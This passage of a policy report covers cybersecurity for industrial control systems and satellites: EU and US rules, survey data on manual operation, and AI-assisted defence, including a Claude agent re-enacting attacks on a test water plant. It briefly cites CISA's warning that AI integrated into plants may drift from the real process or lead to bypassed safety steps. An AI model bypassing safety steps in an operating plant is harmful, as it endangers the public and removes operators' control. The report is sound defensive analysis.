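The guidance aligns with level 3 of the ISA/IEC 62443 standard, so the agencies are in effect advising buyers to stop assuming that attackers lack industrial control skills. But buyers can ignore this advice and choose a cheaper product.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, turns part of the advice into law for manufacturers. As adopted, it says that from 11 September 2026 they must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from 11 December 2027 new products must meet its security requirements. Products already on the market by then need to meet those requirements only if someone substantially modifies them, and identical spare parts are exempt. A plant can therefore lawfully keep an old controller running, and replace a broken one with the same model for as long as the maker supplies it.

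The Act's requirements are also general. CISA notes that they are technology-neutral and that the European Commission intends to request standards for particular products. How strictly a new PLC must check who sent a command will depend heavily on those standards.

Formal protection for spacecraft will take longer. In June 2025 the Commission proposed an EU Space Act that covers cybersecurity as well as debris and collisions. In May 2026 member states still disagreed about its scope, how it should treat satellites with both civil and military uses, and who would enforce it, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, hoped for an agreement in the second half of the year (Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on space act*).

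The European Parliament's industry committee backed the proposed EU Space Act on 19 November (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, 2026), but in December governments rejected a third rewrite (SatNews, *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act*, 2026). Under an earlier timetable, the act was to be adopted in 2027 and apply from around the end of the decade (ISS Tracker, *European Parliament member sees support for EU Space Act there*), which now looks optimistic. A satellite launched in 2029 with weak protection and a 15-year life would probably stay weakly protected until 2044, because operators can seldom repair such weaknesses in orbit.

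American rules for OT are mostly advisory too. In November 2025, the Pentagon issued guidance for its own OT that lists 105 activities based on "zero trust", the principle that a device should not trust anyone merely because of where they are on a network. Capra and colleagues explain that most sites are not expected to carry out all of them. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked CISA for a binding directive on OT in federal buildings.

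There is some evidence that binding rules help. The previous year's SANS survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. However, only 22% of the 330 respondents, about 73 organisations, reported an incident. Of those incidents, 13% caused financial loss or data compromise and 8% a safety or reliability risk, so the comparison rests on perhaps nine cases of the first and six of the second. Regulated sites may also be larger and better funded. The result fits the idea that rules limit damage more than they prevent intrusions, but a few different answers could reverse it.

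### Running a plant by hand

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition on 17 November 2026, argues that if owners cannot keep every attacker out for the next decade, they need to be able to survive a successful attack. The coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from industry, government and the security business. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, covering basic security, AI-based defences for OT, and keeping essential services going during a disruption. Its members include companies that sell industrial security and would gain from the spending it proposes, though they do not sell manual operation.

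In the SANS survey that the coalition cites, only 15% of the 696 practitioners said that staff could keep critical processes producing safely by hand for more than 48 hours if central control were lost. Another 34% thought their sites could partly manage this, and 40% could not say. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a separate, smaller survey in which every senior security executive who answered expected production to continue even if attackers took over the whole office network. That scenario is different, because an attack on the office network may leave the controllers working. But only 14% of those executives reported routine technical testing, so their confidence is weak evidence against what the practitioners said.

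Forty-eight hours is also short compared with many ransomware outages. In the same survey, 31% of ransomware incidents kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days and 11% for one to three months, so at least 42% caused outages of more than a week.

Manual operation also depends on scarce expertise, in this case that of the plant's own staff. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk. An operator who learned the job on a screen may never have opened the valves by hand. Practice helps, or at least raises confidence. Among organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in their continuity planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and they may not have had to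 carry out such a restoration.

### Whether defenders gain more from AI

Optimists argue that AI should help owners more than attackers because owners start with the manuals, the project files and years of readings from the plant, which an outsider has to steal or do without. PLCBench gives this some support, since richer data about the process helped the weaker models a good deal. A utility could presumably benefit similarly from its own data when it asks a model which alarm settings matter most, or whether the program in a PLC still matches the approved copy.

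Owners can also rehearse attacks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a Claude-based agent that PNNL used to re-enact attacks on a model water treatment plant it runs for CISA. When one of the researchers' prepared tools failed, Claude noticed and used another known technique. PNNL estimates that the work took three hours instead of multiple weeks. If that is right, the agent was at least about 27 times faster, counting two working weeks as 80 hours. PNNL ran the experiment in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models could probably do more.

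PNNL's researchers, however, are specialists who had built the agent's tools and had a realistic plant on which mistakes did not matter. The experiment is good evidence that AI saves experts time, but much weaker evidence that a utility with two operators and no security staff could do the same.

A faster test also shortens only part of the time a repair takes. If a test takes three weeks and the owner then waits 49 weeks for an outage in which to make the repair, cutting the test to three hours shortens the total by about 6%, and attackers do not have to wait for outages. *The Patch You Can't Push*, an essay on space security, describes this imbalance for satellites, where AI finds flaws quickly but operators repair them as slowly as ever.

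The essay's main recommendation is to use AI before launch. Builders would run AI reviews on every version of the flight software, including old code reused from earlier missions. They would also apply formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires, to the part that handles commands. Proofs were once too expensive for most missions, but the essay argues that AI has made them affordable for small, well-defined components. Defenders seem to have their greatest advantage before launch, because the builder has the source code, can change anything, and faces no deadline from an attacker. Makers of new PLCs have the same advantage, but this does not help the owner of a 20-year-old controller that its maker no longer supports.

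Many existing owners also lack the information that is supposed to give them an advantage. In the 2026 survey, only 13% of respondents reported full visibility across their office and industrial systems. Old plants may contain devices that nobody has listed. John Strand, owner of the security consultancy Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice was good but 15 or 20 years late. He said owners cannot easily replace many old systems and cannot isolate some of them without serious operational problems.

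Adding AI to the plant itself brings further risks. CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written with its Australian counterpart, warns that a model of a process can drift away from the real one over time, and that AI may lead to bypassed safety steps. Robert Lee, chief executive of Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its plants. Dragos sells that monitoring, but his warning is consistent with CISA's. A small utility would do better to use AI to explain a manual or draft a procedure for an operator to check than to let it change settings.

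#### Help for small utilities

Sabin lists several support programmes launched in autumn 2026 by the White House, AI companies including Anthropic, and the security industry, where Accenture, Dragos and SANS set up a foundation to strengthen the defences of US utilities. The programmes aim to lower costs and provide resources for operators who are short of staff and money and cannot risk interrupting a service to test or upgrade it.

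In early December the programmes were still too new to judge by results. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so a programme that reached 1,000 a year would take 50 years to reach them all. Much of the most urgent work is simple, though. Greig reports that many of the devices hit in the summer's attacks on hundreds of water systems should never have been on the internet, or had default passwords or none. A utility can fix that without an AI model or a new controller, but somebody has to find the device. Outside suppliers often connected these devices to the internet, so a programme that worked through suppliers could reach many utilities at once.
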